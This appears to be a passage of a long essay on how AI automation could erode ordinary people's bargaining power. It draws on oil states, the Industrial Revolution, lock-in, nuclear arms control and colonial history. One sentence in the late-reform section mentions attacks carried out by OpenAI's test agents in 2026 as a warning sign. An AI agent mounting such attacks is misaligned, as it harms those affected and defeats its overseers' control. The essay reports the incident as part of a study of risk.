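The miners' next national strike began in 1984 and failed after a year. The government had built up large stocks of coal, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. A few indispensable workers therefore keep their power only until the government or their employer finds a way to do without them, and that power doesn't extend to everyone else. If a highly automated country depended on a few thousand data centre technicians, its rulers could pay those technicians very well and concede nothing to anyone else.

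The arithmetic could also overstate the strikers' power. If idle AI systems could take over most of their tasks within a day, even a strike by people who produced 40 percent of output would barely reduce it.

### Revenue, police and armies

Governments now depend on workers for much of their revenue. Income taxes and social contributions, which fall mostly on wages, provide about half of tax revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Taxes on company profits provided 11.5 percent in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. If wages collapsed, governments would have to raise much more from a small number of very profitable companies. Those companies could then threaten to withhold investment or leave, which would give them some of the leverage that workers had lost.

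How much bargaining power citizens keep depends on whether the owners of AI can move their wealth elsewhere. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) thinks that digital know-how can be used almost anywhere and is hard to control across borders. He sees this as good for democracy, because owners who can escape high taxes have less to fear from voters. Von Knebel worries that AI wealth will be more like oil, which stays where it is and gives its owners a reason to oppose democracy. A trained model is easy to copy, but chips, data centres and power stations are expensive to move, so each may be right about part of the industry. Where Boix is right, the mobility that makes owners tolerate elections also limits what citizens who no longer earn wages can gain by voting.

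Governing has also required a lot of human labour. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and nearly twice as many informants in 1989, or roughly one person in sixty. In October of that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and troops assembled to stop them held back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the checks that come from relying on people for this work. A government could watch people without recruiting their neighbours, and the forces it sent against a crowd might include nobody who could refuse. Boix reports that China already had 176 million surveillance cameras in 2017.

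AI officials would also remove a less visible check on government. Clerks, tax inspectors and judges use their discretion, and some delay carrying out orders they think are wrong. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to like AI administrators partly because, if governments can control them, they would not take bribes, build up their own followings or object on grounds of conscience. Ending bribery and personal followings would be a real benefit, but a government could hardly do so this way without also losing officials' conscientious objections.

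Armies are much further from this point. Ukraine has used millions of drones against Russia, yet it lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it was short of soldiers. Automated forces would still need people to supply and repair them, at least until robots could do that too. Von Knebel suggests that cheap autonomous weapons could also help citizens by spreading beyond governments and making revolts a threat to them again, but he notes that terrorists could get the weapons as easily as anyone else.

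Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the vote suggests that the automation of force matters more than the automation of work. In the earlier example, a poor person earned 50 a year, a rich person earned 300, and a revolution would leave each poor person with 60. Suppose that automation cuts the poor person's earnings to 5 and raises the rich person's to 480, with total output unchanged. A revolution would still leave each poor person with 60, but with taxes limited to 40 percent, the elite could raise a poor person's income only to 43. Preventing a revolt would take a tax of about 58 percent. Losing their work therefore gives the poor more reason to rebel, and the elite can ignore them only if a rebellion cannot succeed.

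The model assumes that the poor can organise when an opportunity arises. Factories and unions once helped them do that, and people without jobs would have to find another way. But the third step of the argument, about force and administration, matters more than the amount of writing about jobs would suggest.

### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state is a country whose government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. *The Intelligence Curse* takes its name from the "resource curse", the tendency of such countries to do worse than those with more varied economies. If governments that don't need their people's taxes tend to neglect those people or deny them a vote, we should see this in oil states.

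Early evidence that oil wealth hinders democracy looked fairly clear. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. He tested three explanations and found some support for each. Oil might let governments buy off discontent with low taxes and patronage, pay for stronger security forces, or make a country rich without the social changes that usually favour democracy.

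Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing different countries cannot show that resources cause dictatorship. A weak state may leave a country dependent on oil, because other industries fail to develop, and may also make it a dictatorship. They therefore followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on their resources.

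Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, split the same data by period. They found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that from about 1980 oil clearly made transitions to democracy less likely. *The Big Oil Change* attributes this to governments in developing countries taking control, during the 1970s, of oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on three standard measures of democracy and freedom. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

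The best-supported claim is that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, as Ross (2013) concludes in a review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. That is some reason to expect AI revenue to help existing dictators stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it would turn democracies into dictatorships.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters who collects the money. A country that bought its AI from American or Chinese companies could lose its wage taxes and have no AI profits to tax in their place. Its government would be more like that of a poor country before the 1970s, when foreign companies exported its oil, than that of a rich oil state.

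Oil income does not have the same effect everywhere. *The Intelligence Curse* draws on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog to compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 a person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and both were ruled by autocrats who had held power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion and spent heavily to win people over, while Equatorial Guinea's president had less reason to do so.

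Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil in 1969. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for every citizen. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good evidence that strong institutions can control a sudden source of wealth, but weaker evidence that they can do so without popular bargaining power, because Norwegians never lost theirs. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and most of the rest comes from people working in other parts of the economy.

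The Gulf states may be a closer match. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. The economy hardly needs citizens' labour, but they get secure government jobs, free health care and help with housing. They have very little say in politics. The economy does need the migrants' labour, but they have even fewer rights because the government can send them home. It seems plausible that citizens of an automated autocracy would also be comfortable but powerless. Von Knebel suspects that governments of this kind might be the most stable, since they would also have popular support.

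Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken popular bargaining power more than oil does. Oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and its people's skills, but AI would keep improving. Oil revenue also only pays for soldiers and officials, while AI could replace them.

### Votes, taxes and shares

People whose labour nobody needs have no economic leverage, but in a working democracy their votes can still protect them. Pensioners cannot strike, and few would be useful to an army, yet the average rich democracy spends more public money on pensions than on schools and universities. Pensioners get this money largely because they vote.

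Pensioners, though, are a minority in countries that still depend on their children's work. Their votes count because officials, police and soldiers accept the result of an election, and most of those people would lose something if their country stopped holding elections. An army of AI systems might protect an election more reliably than human soldiers under an ambitious general if it were built to refuse unlawful orders, but it would be far more dangerous if it were built to obey one person. Much would depend on who wrote the systems' instructions, and on whether courts and parliaments could check those instructions before the systems replaced the human forces.

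Governments could also tax the owners of AI and give the money to everyone. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, and they still drill there. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a country which did this with AI would fall behind rivals that let their companies reinvest. That pressure is real but not decisive, because a very rich country could accept slightly slower growth. Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper problem. Taxing capital could replace lost wages, but people who depended on government payments would lack the bargaining power they had when the government needed their taxes.

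Shared ownership is meant to avoid this dependence. Boix suggests "universal basic capital", a sum given to each person at birth and perhaps funded by a tax on robots. Recipients could spend only the returns, and only as adults. He would introduce it if AI created a permanently unemployed class.

Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale, paying its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The dividend survives because politicians who want to abolish it would face angry voters. Shares in AI companies would be harder to take away than a yearly payment if they were ordinary private property. But property also depends on the state to enforce it, and even rich shareholders can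 lose theirs when a government nationalises their company.

Some people may remain necessary. Most parents would want a human teacher for their children, for example. *The Intelligence Curse* replies by asking who would pay for the school once a government no longer needed educated workers. But voters who controlled the taxes on AI companies could pay for schools because they liked them, whatever the effect on production. The reply assumes that voters would have lost this control, which is what it needs to show, so it is a better reply for a country where they already have.

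A more general objection is that democracies outlast the conditions that produced them. Boix counts 69 collapses of democracy between 1800 and 2007. Half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 a person, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000 (in 1996 dollars). He thinks elections help democracies recover from economic shocks, because politicians who ignore the losers can lose office. He thinks this works as long as the shock is not too sudden or large and politicians answer to voters more than to donors. He worries about donors because the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

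Every rich democracy in Boix's count also needed its workers, so his data cannot separate the effect of wealth from the effect of that need. Older cases suggest that privileges can survive for a long time on habit and then end quickly. Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors. They fought hardly any wars for more than two centuries after 1615 but kept their stipends, partly because they also staffed the administration. In 1873 a new government began to conscript commoners, whom it could train to use modern rifles. Within three years it had abolished the stipends and banned most samurai from wearing swords, and in 1877 its conscripts defeated the last large samurai revolt. Democratic citizens might do better, because the samurai were only a small part of the population and had never won their position in elections.

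### Evidence from jobs

Only the first step of the argument, about work, shows up much in ordinary statistics so far. The most discussed evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The paper uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow workers in jobs that AI can partly do, such as software development and customer service. From late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed workers of the same age, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. There was no such relative decline among older workers in the same jobs. An August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put employment of the young workers 19 percent below that of their peers.

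AI is not the only possible cause. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates from near zero in March 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law that year made software development more expensive. All three would have hurt young programmers at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for shocks that affect all of them equally, but not for a firm's decision to cut junior programmers first when money is tight. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology companies, which counts against the simplest version of these explanations. The case of graduates is less clear, since unemployment among recent American graduates had already risen above the rate for all workers before ChatGPT.

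By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no effect on pay or hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT appeared. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. Its data end before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks. An average for existing workers could also miss firms that hire fewer beginners, so both studies may be right.

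Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American income as stable at around 60 percent for over a century, while Boix cites figures that show a fall from about 64 percent for most of the post-war period to 58 percent since the mid-1980s. Either way, any change has been small compared with what general automation would bring, and most of it came before chatbots.

Even if AI caused the whole gap among young workers, the economy would still be close to the first row of the strike example, because they are a small part of the workforce. Recent strikes also show that studios and ports could not yet do without their workers. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. In October 2024 American dockworkers struck for three days, won a 62 percent pay rise over six years, and later got protections against automation.

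Employment figures would be a poor measure of lost political power, because people could become easy to replace while still employed, and those who lost their jobs could still vote. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money, and treats it as a warning sign if a state relies on AI companies as heavily as Norway relies on oil. But the share of revenue from AI companies would rise sharply only after they had replaced a great many workers, and by then strikes might already have lost much of their force.

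## Which historical lessons still hold

Workers could lose bargaining power before any statistic registers the loss, so people who rely on history need to know in advance which of its lessons depend on that power. Most of what writers on AI take from past revolutions comes down to seven lessons:

1. New technology does not share its gains automatically.
2. Early arrangements persist.
3. Institutions eventually catch up.
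4. Elites concede under pressure from below.
5. Countries that adopt a technology late copy rules that others have tested.
6. The benefits wait until people reorganise.
7. Detailed forecasts fail.

Each lesson depended on some condition that may hold in one of the three scenarios and fail in another, so each lesson needs to be judged separately for each scenario.

### Shared gains and Engels' pause

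In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that the statistics largely support him. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent, while the purchasing power of the average wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and purchasing power by 123 percent. Workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40 percent.

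Allen explains both periods with one model. The new inventions made machinery so profitable that the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent a year to more than 20. Owners saved much of this income and used it to build more mills. Wages lagged until the country had enough machinery to use the inventions fully, then rose with productivity. In this model, unequal incomes provided the savings for the investment that eventually ended the pause in wage growth.

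Other historians dispute the numbers. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, collects four estimates of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840:

| Source of the estimate | Rise in real wages |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

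Crafts also corrects the rise in output per worker to about 39 percent. If Clark is right, workers' pay rose more than output per worker, and there was no pause. Humphries and Weisdorf built their figures from the pay of men hired by the year. Earlier historians had multiplied a day's wage by a guess at the days worked, and *Unreal Wages?* argues that the guess was too low for the Industrial Revolution. On that view, yearly incomes rose partly because people worked more days. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates.

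Crafts accepts Feinstein's wage estimates but rejects Allen's conclusion about shares. To calculate workers' share of national income, wages and output have to be adjusted for the same prices. Allen adjusted wages for the cost of living, but Britain's output included a great deal of cotton cloth, whose price was falling sharply, so an employer who paid the same wage as before was giving up more cloth for each week of work. Crafts adjusts both for the price of output and finds that workers received 55.8 percent of national income in 1800 and 60.2 percent in 1860. Allen's figure for the decade ending in 1860 is 44.4 percent. On Crafts's figures, profits grew at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8 percent in 1770 to 8.5 percent in 1860.

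Allen had partly anticipated this objection by also calculating the shares in current prices, which need no adjustment. Workers' share still fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841. But Crafts used better estimates of output that other historians published after Allen's paper, so his account of the shares is probably more accurate. Even he finds that what workers could buy rose by only 27 percent between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44 percent.

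Bad luck may also explain some of the lag. Britain fought France for most of the years between 1793 and 1815, harvests failed, and the Corn Laws (tariffs on imported grain) kept food expensive until 1846. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a Washington think tank, cites such disruptions as a reason not to expect a similar pause from AI. Allen argues that his model reproduces both the stagnation and the recovery without them. That is some evidence against the luck explanation, but a model that fits one country's history cannot rule it out.

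The lesson that gains are not shared automatically holds whoever is right about average wages, because nobody disputes what happened to the handloom weavers. According to Crafts, they earned 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence in 1805, when machines were spinning plenty of cheap yarn for them, and 75 pence again by 1830, when machines were weaving too. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. The lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846, so new kinds of work did appear, but Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that the weavers had few other options.

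In *Power and Progress* (2023), which Carvalho summarises, Acemoglu and Johnson followed technology from the plough to AI and concluded that it raises wages only under certain conditions. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), from MIT's Stone Center, describes these conditions as new tasks, or new demand in related industries, together with enough power for workers to claim a share of the gains. With AI, Acemoglu and Johnson feared "so-so automation", in which a machine replaces people without doing the work much better, so workers lose their jobs and there is little extra output to share. They wanted developers to build tools that make people more productive instead.

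They also expected AI to be too limited to cause mass unemployment. If that turns out to be wrong, their warning still holds, because in all three scenarios the owners of machines receive the gains first, and everyone else gets a share only if the owners need them or a government makes the owners pay.

Workers eventually gained from industrialisation, but this depended on a condition that could fail. In Allen's model, investment in machinery ended Engels' pause by making each worker more valuable, because machines needed people to run them. Under general automation, another data centre would add to the supply of labour and push wages down, so more investment would prolong the pause.

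A Financial Times column, *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, argues that wage records are the wrong place to look for lessons, partly because they are patchy and partly because Britain in the 1830s did not have universal suffrage. Workers who lose their jobs to AI today can demand a share of the gains at the next election, which the weavers could not do.

### Lock-in and its critics

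*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, is the standard account of how an early choice persists. Offices bought QWERTY typewriters because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and in US Navy tests that David cites, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

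The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how chance can decide which technology everyone ends up using. In an invented example based on his reasoning, people choose one at a time between technologies A and B, and each person is equally likely to favour either. A person gets 10 units of benefit from the technology they favour and 7 from the other, plus 1 for everyone who has already chosen the same one, because more users mean more spare parts and more people who can help. At first everybody chooses the one they favour. Once A is four users ahead, even people who favour B do better with A, since 7 plus 4 is more than 10, so everybody chooses A from then on. It takes 16 people on average for one technology to get four users ahead, and A and B are equally likely to do so.

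If people in the example adopted a technology ten times as fast, the sixteenth adopter would arrive ten times as soon. But learning which technology works better over many years might take just as long, so more choices would be settled before anyone had good evidence about them.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. They argued that the Navy's tests were badly designed and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, probably had a hand in them. A government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three kinds of persistence that David's account treats as one. An old standard may be as good as any other, or people may regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. The only real failure, in their view, is a choice that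 people knew was worse and could have avoided at a reasonable cost. They thought such cases were rare because anyone who owns a better standard can profit by helping people to switch. Compact discs, for example, overtook vinyl records in less than ten years.

The argument that people can escape a bad standard works well for keyboards and music, where somebody can own the better alternative and sell it, but much less well for constitutions. Wyoming has under 600,000 people and California about 39 million, but each has two seats in the US Senate, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote there without its consent. Nobody can own a better design for the Senate and profit from selling it, and the states that benefit from the current rule can block a change.

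Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, doubts that even political choices last very long. In his 2018 talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, he names the major religions as the clearest exceptions and says that few other choices have lasted even hundreds of years. He adds in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), that ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years but has little influence now. Institutions that survive also change. He thinks the framers of the American constitution would be glad that the government still has separate branches but horrified by how powerful the presidency has become.

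Old social arrangements usually ended because the people who maintained them died, changed their minds or lost a fight. General automation could remove some of these causes of change. For example, a police force of AI systems would not retire or become disillusioned. Garfinkel suggests that if people write their values and institutions into software and then step back from running things, the result might be much harder to change than a traditional institution.

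Technical standards might become easier to change, however, because an AI system could rewrite old programs for a new standard and would have no typing habits to unlearn. Under general automation, the lesson therefore becomes weaker for technical standards and stronger for political control. In the other two scenarios it holds much as before, though people in a compressed decade would have less time to choose well. Carvalho fears that governments desperate for economic growth will give AI companies a separate legal regime. Companies that benefited from it would have strong reason to defend it, as small states defend the Senate.

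### Harms that a late reform can repair

Institutions caught up with factories because the damage became visible, people complained, and Parliament was still able to act. Reform could succeed even decades late because the damage did not destroy anyone's ability to reform, which is the condition that matters most for AI.

Societies can adapt to a technological revolution too late to help many of the people who live through it. Cholera killed tens of thousands of people in the crowded Victorian towns that industry had built. In 1854 the doctor John Snow traced an outbreak in London to a water pump, the city then built new sewers, and by the early twentieth century much of the gap between urban and rural death rates had closed. The LessWrong post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that the people who lived through the largest technological revolutions mostly ended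 up worse off. On its account, farming worsened health for about ten thousand years and industry did harm for about a century. AI's harmful phase might be much shorter, though the post warns that it could still include a nuclear war or an engineered plague. The post acknowledges that two or three revolutions are a very small sample.

Late reforms can sometimes undo damage as well as stop it. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, and the layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040. The damage from carbon dioxide is harder to undo, because some of the gas stays in the air for thousands of years. Coal that British mills burned in 1833 is still warming the planet slightly. So even the Industrial Revolution, the favourite example of a successful settlement, caused a harm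 that governments still have not brought under control.

AI could cause harms of both kinds:

| Harm | What a reform that comes late could do |
|---|---|
| Unfair screening of job applicants | Stop it and compensate the victims |
| Lost wages | Pay people, if the government still has the money and a reason to |
| Loss of human skills | Rebuild them over a generation, if anyone can still teach them |
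| Release of a dangerous open-weight model | Punish the developer, but not recall the copies |
| A virus that somebody designed with AI | Provide vaccines, but not bring back the dead |
| Control of the army and courts by a small group | Very little, because that group would decide on the reform |

Carvalho thinks people may lose skills because competition with AI could discourage them from learning and leave them fewer successful people to learn from. AI could then overtake people partly because people had become less capable.

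A law against an irreversible harm has to take effect before the harm happens, so a longer lag means a greater risk. Suppose such a harm has a 1 percent chance of happening each year until a law prevents it. If the law takes 48 years, as it did from the power loom to the Factory Act, the harm has a 38 percent chance of happening first. If the law takes five years, the chance is about 5 percent. Even if legislators passed eight weak laws in those 48 years and learned from each, the chance would still be 38 percent unless some of those laws reduced the risk.

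Garfinkel argues that if AI improves gradually, people will probably see small failures before large ones and can prepare. But he admits that warnings may not be enough, since people have had plenty of warning about climate change and still do too little. The attacks by OpenAI's test agents in 2026 were a warning of this kind, and OpenAI did pause some of its training afterwards.

Makrehchi thinks that societies have always absorbed new technologies in the end, but makes an exception for AI's most extreme risks. That exception seems right. The lesson mostly holds under slow diffusion, but in a compressed decade it holds only for harms that people can reverse. Under general automation it is doubtful even for some reversible harms, because people who had lost their bargaining power might be unable to make anyone fix the damage.

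### Pressure, copying, reorganisation and forecasts

Elites made concessions because ordinary people could punish refusal with strikes, riots and mutinies, as they did in the decades when European men won the vote. This worked because elites either depended on ordinary people or could not reliably suppress them. That would still be true under slow diffusion. In a compressed decade, strikes would still hurt, but less so as machines produced more of the country's output. Under general automation, elites would no longer need people's work, so the lesson would hold only if soldiers and police were still human or if elections still decided who commanded the machines.

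Countries that adopted factories late could copy rules that had already been tested elsewhere. Late adopters can still do this when a technology spreads slowly. In a compressed decade, they could do it for rules whose effects show within a year or two, such as a ban on fake intimate images. If general automation came quickly, they would mostly lose this option, because they would have to decide how to replace wages before anyone could see how a country fares over thirty years without them. If general automation took fifty years to spread, the lesson would largely hold.

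The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) repeats the familiar lesson that a general-purpose technology has its full effect only after the economy reorganises. AI that could plan the reorganisation would remove one cause of the delay seen with the electric motor, but people would still have to replace old equipment. The lesson therefore holds under slow diffusion and partly holds in a compressed decade. Under general automation, it applies mainly to buildings, power supplies and laws.

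Detailed forecasts failed because the outcome depended on inventions and political choices that nobody had yet made. David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Marx all expected real wages to stay flat as capitalism grew. According to Allen, Ricardo and Malthus blamed population growth and Marx blamed labour-saving machines. All three described the early nineteenth century fairly well, but wages began to rise with productivity at about the time Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England*. Broader forecasts have sometimes done better. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the earth. He was right about the cause but badly wrong about the timing, expecting a large effect to take thousands of years. The lesson about detailed forecasts holds in every scenario, for predictions of abundance as well as ruin.

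| Lesson | Condition | Slow diffusion | Compressed decade | General automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains are not shared automatically | Some people own the machines and others live on wages | Holds | Holds | Holds, and later sharing is less likely |
| Early arrangements persist | No one person or company gains enough to pay for a change | Holds | Holds, with less time to choose | Weaker for technical standards, stronger for political control |
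| Institutions eventually catch up | People can still repair or stop the damage | Mostly holds | Holds for reversible harms | Doubtful |
| Elites concede under pressure | Elites need ordinary people or cannot suppress them | Holds | Holds, but strikes weaken | Fails if machines also do the policing and fighting |
| Late adopters copy tested rules | Results arrive before the choice | Holds | Holds for quick results | Mostly fails if change is fast |
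| Benefits wait on reorganisation | People must redesign work and replace equipment | Holds | Partly holds | Holds for buildings and laws |
| Detailed forecasts fail | Outcomes depend on choices nobody has made | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The lessons that hold in every column are warnings. The lessons most at risk of failing under general automation are the ones people find reassuring: that institutions catch up, that elites give way, and that others will have tested the rules first.

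### When the differences combine

The table treats each lesson separately, but the differences between AI and earlier technologies could make one another worse. The most serious combination is slow institutions and falling bargaining power. British workers gained the vote in stages in 1867, 1884 and 1918, and employers needed their labour throughout. If machines had made most of that labour unnecessary in 1860, Parliament would have faced much less pressure to extend the vote.

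Rights take a long time to win even when many people want them. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and Americans needed 18 years to amend the Constitution to allow one. If workers had only ten years between seeing the danger and losing their leverage, a campaign of that length would fail. A compressed decade that led into general automation would therefore be workers' best time to bargain, and possibly their last. But wages might rise during that decade, in which case few people would feel any urgency.

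Lock-in could do more harm if AI spreads to many countries at once. Countries industrialised one after another, so later ones could learn from earlier mistakes. If 50 governments adopt the same untested AI rule within a year, and companies build their products around it, any mistake in the rule would affect all of them and be expensive to correct. A government that wanted to depart from the common rule might also depend on foreign AI. Carvalho imagines AI companies cutting off a country's access, which would be equivalent to a national strike. Under general automation, the power to strike would thus pass from workers to the owners of the systems that replaced them.

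Faster growth would make sharing the gains easier to afford, but it would not give the owners a reason to share them. Suppose a century of progress in ten years makes the economy 3.5 times as large. A tenth of the new output would then equal 35 percent of the old output, about the share of output that the average rich country collects in taxes today. Compensating everyone who lost a job would take a smaller share of the economy than any welfare state has so far.

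### The 1750 objection

All of this assumes that people can change how a technological revolution turns out, which Garfinkel doubts. In the 2018 talk he imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants to make industrialisation go well for people living today, and says it is not clear that he could have done much. In the 2020 interview he moves the date back to 1750 and suggests that the man could have tried to spread inventions faster, or to help whichever country seemed likely to lead the world best. But Britain's dominance faded within 200 years, and perhaps no person or organisation could have changed the outcome. Garfinkel concludes that the importance of an event is a poor measure of anyone's leverage over it. People have leverage only when an outcome could go either way, would then last, and has effects they can foresee.

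The objection is strong against the argument that working on AI must matter because AI matters. It is weaker against the claim that people could steer AI, because two of the obstacles in 1750 have shrunk. Nobody then knew that an industrial revolution was coming, but governments and companies now discuss advanced AI constantly. Industrialisation also came from thousands of inventors and mill owners, while a handful of companies build the leading AI models. Garfinkel himself says the case for working on AI is stronger if large changes are near, because people can then guess what the technology will look like.

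His standard is also unusually demanding because it requires effects that last many generations. The reformers who limited children's hours in 1833 would fail it if better-off parents would have kept their children out of the mills by 1900 anyway. They still improved the lives of the children working at the time.

The British campaign against slavery may be an example of people early in the Industrial Revolution doing lasting good on purpose. In 1787 Thomas Clarkson and eleven others founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Some historians think abolition was far from inevitable, and it has lasted for nearly two centuries. The campaigners could tell it would be good without predicting anything about steam power. However, British cotton mills kept buying from the American South, where the number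 of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. The campaigners changed the law of one empire but had much less effect on an industry that spanned several countries.

The remaining problem is knowing what to aim for. Garfinkel points out that if someone locks in one part of the world while everything else changes, it is hard to guess whether that part will still be good. Lempel mentions the rules scientists drew up for genetic engineering in the 1970s, well before the technology had large effects. Some of those norms survived, and scientists still treat them as the standard even though they don't cover some dangerous experiments. This fits the lesson about forecasts, and it favours early rules that people can revise over ones that settle the details.

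### Nuclear weapons and colonial conquest

Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that if AI replaces human labour in most kinds of work, only the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution would compare with it. But the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is weakest for irreversible harm and for what happens to people the powerful no longer need, and other precedents may be better guides to both.

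The atomic bomb is the obvious precedent for irreversible harm. Makrehchi compares AI with nuclear technology because both have peaceful and military uses and both could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo. The hopeful lesson is that rivals can agree to limit a dangerous technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970, and two years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles.

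Nuclear agreements needed each side to be able to check on the other. Satellites could count missile silos, and inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which countries can make only in large plants. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not the program running in it. Makrehchi notes that AI models also spread cheaply once released, and he expects treaties to be too slow. Advanced chips are easier to check because they are scarce and come from few factories, so a nuclear-style agreement on AI would probably have to cover them.

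The nuclear comparison also misleads about money, as Tooze argues, and about use. A nuclear weapon can deter without being launched, while AI is useful only when people run it, so countries that agreed not to use AI would give up far more. The arms race is a less reassuring precedent than it looks. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came twenty-five years after the first bomb, and the world survived the missile crisis partly through luck, so one success of that kind is weak evidence about the odds of another.

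Carvalho names the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as the closest precedent to his worst case for people whom the powerful no longer need. Colonists who wanted labour often enslaved people or forced them to work, while settlers who mainly wanted land had little use for the people living on it and drove them out or killed them.

Bargaining power can vanish, as it did for Native nations in North America's Great Lakes region. For more than a century, they traded furs with rival European powers and fought as their allies. Each power had to treat them with some respect because they could join a rival. After Britain and the United States made peace in 1815, neither needed them as allies, and the Americans took most of their land within a few decades. Further south, the Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority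 over their territory. The federal government still forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave, and some 4,000 died. Legal rights won before a group loses its bargaining power may therefore not be enough to protect it.

Conquest is a poor guide in other respects. In the Americas, diseases such as smallpox probably killed more people than the colonists did, and the automation of work has no equivalent. Technology mattered less than people often suppose, since Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of many thousands of Tlaxcalan soldiers. Countries with less industry did not always lose, either. Ethiopia beat an Italian army in 1896, largely with guns it had bought from Europeans.

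The conquerors were also foreigners who answered to governments far away. The owners of AI companies are subject to the laws of countries whose citizens can vote and still do most of the work. The Cherokee had treaties and a court ruling, but no vote in Georgia or in the Congress that passed the law to remove them.
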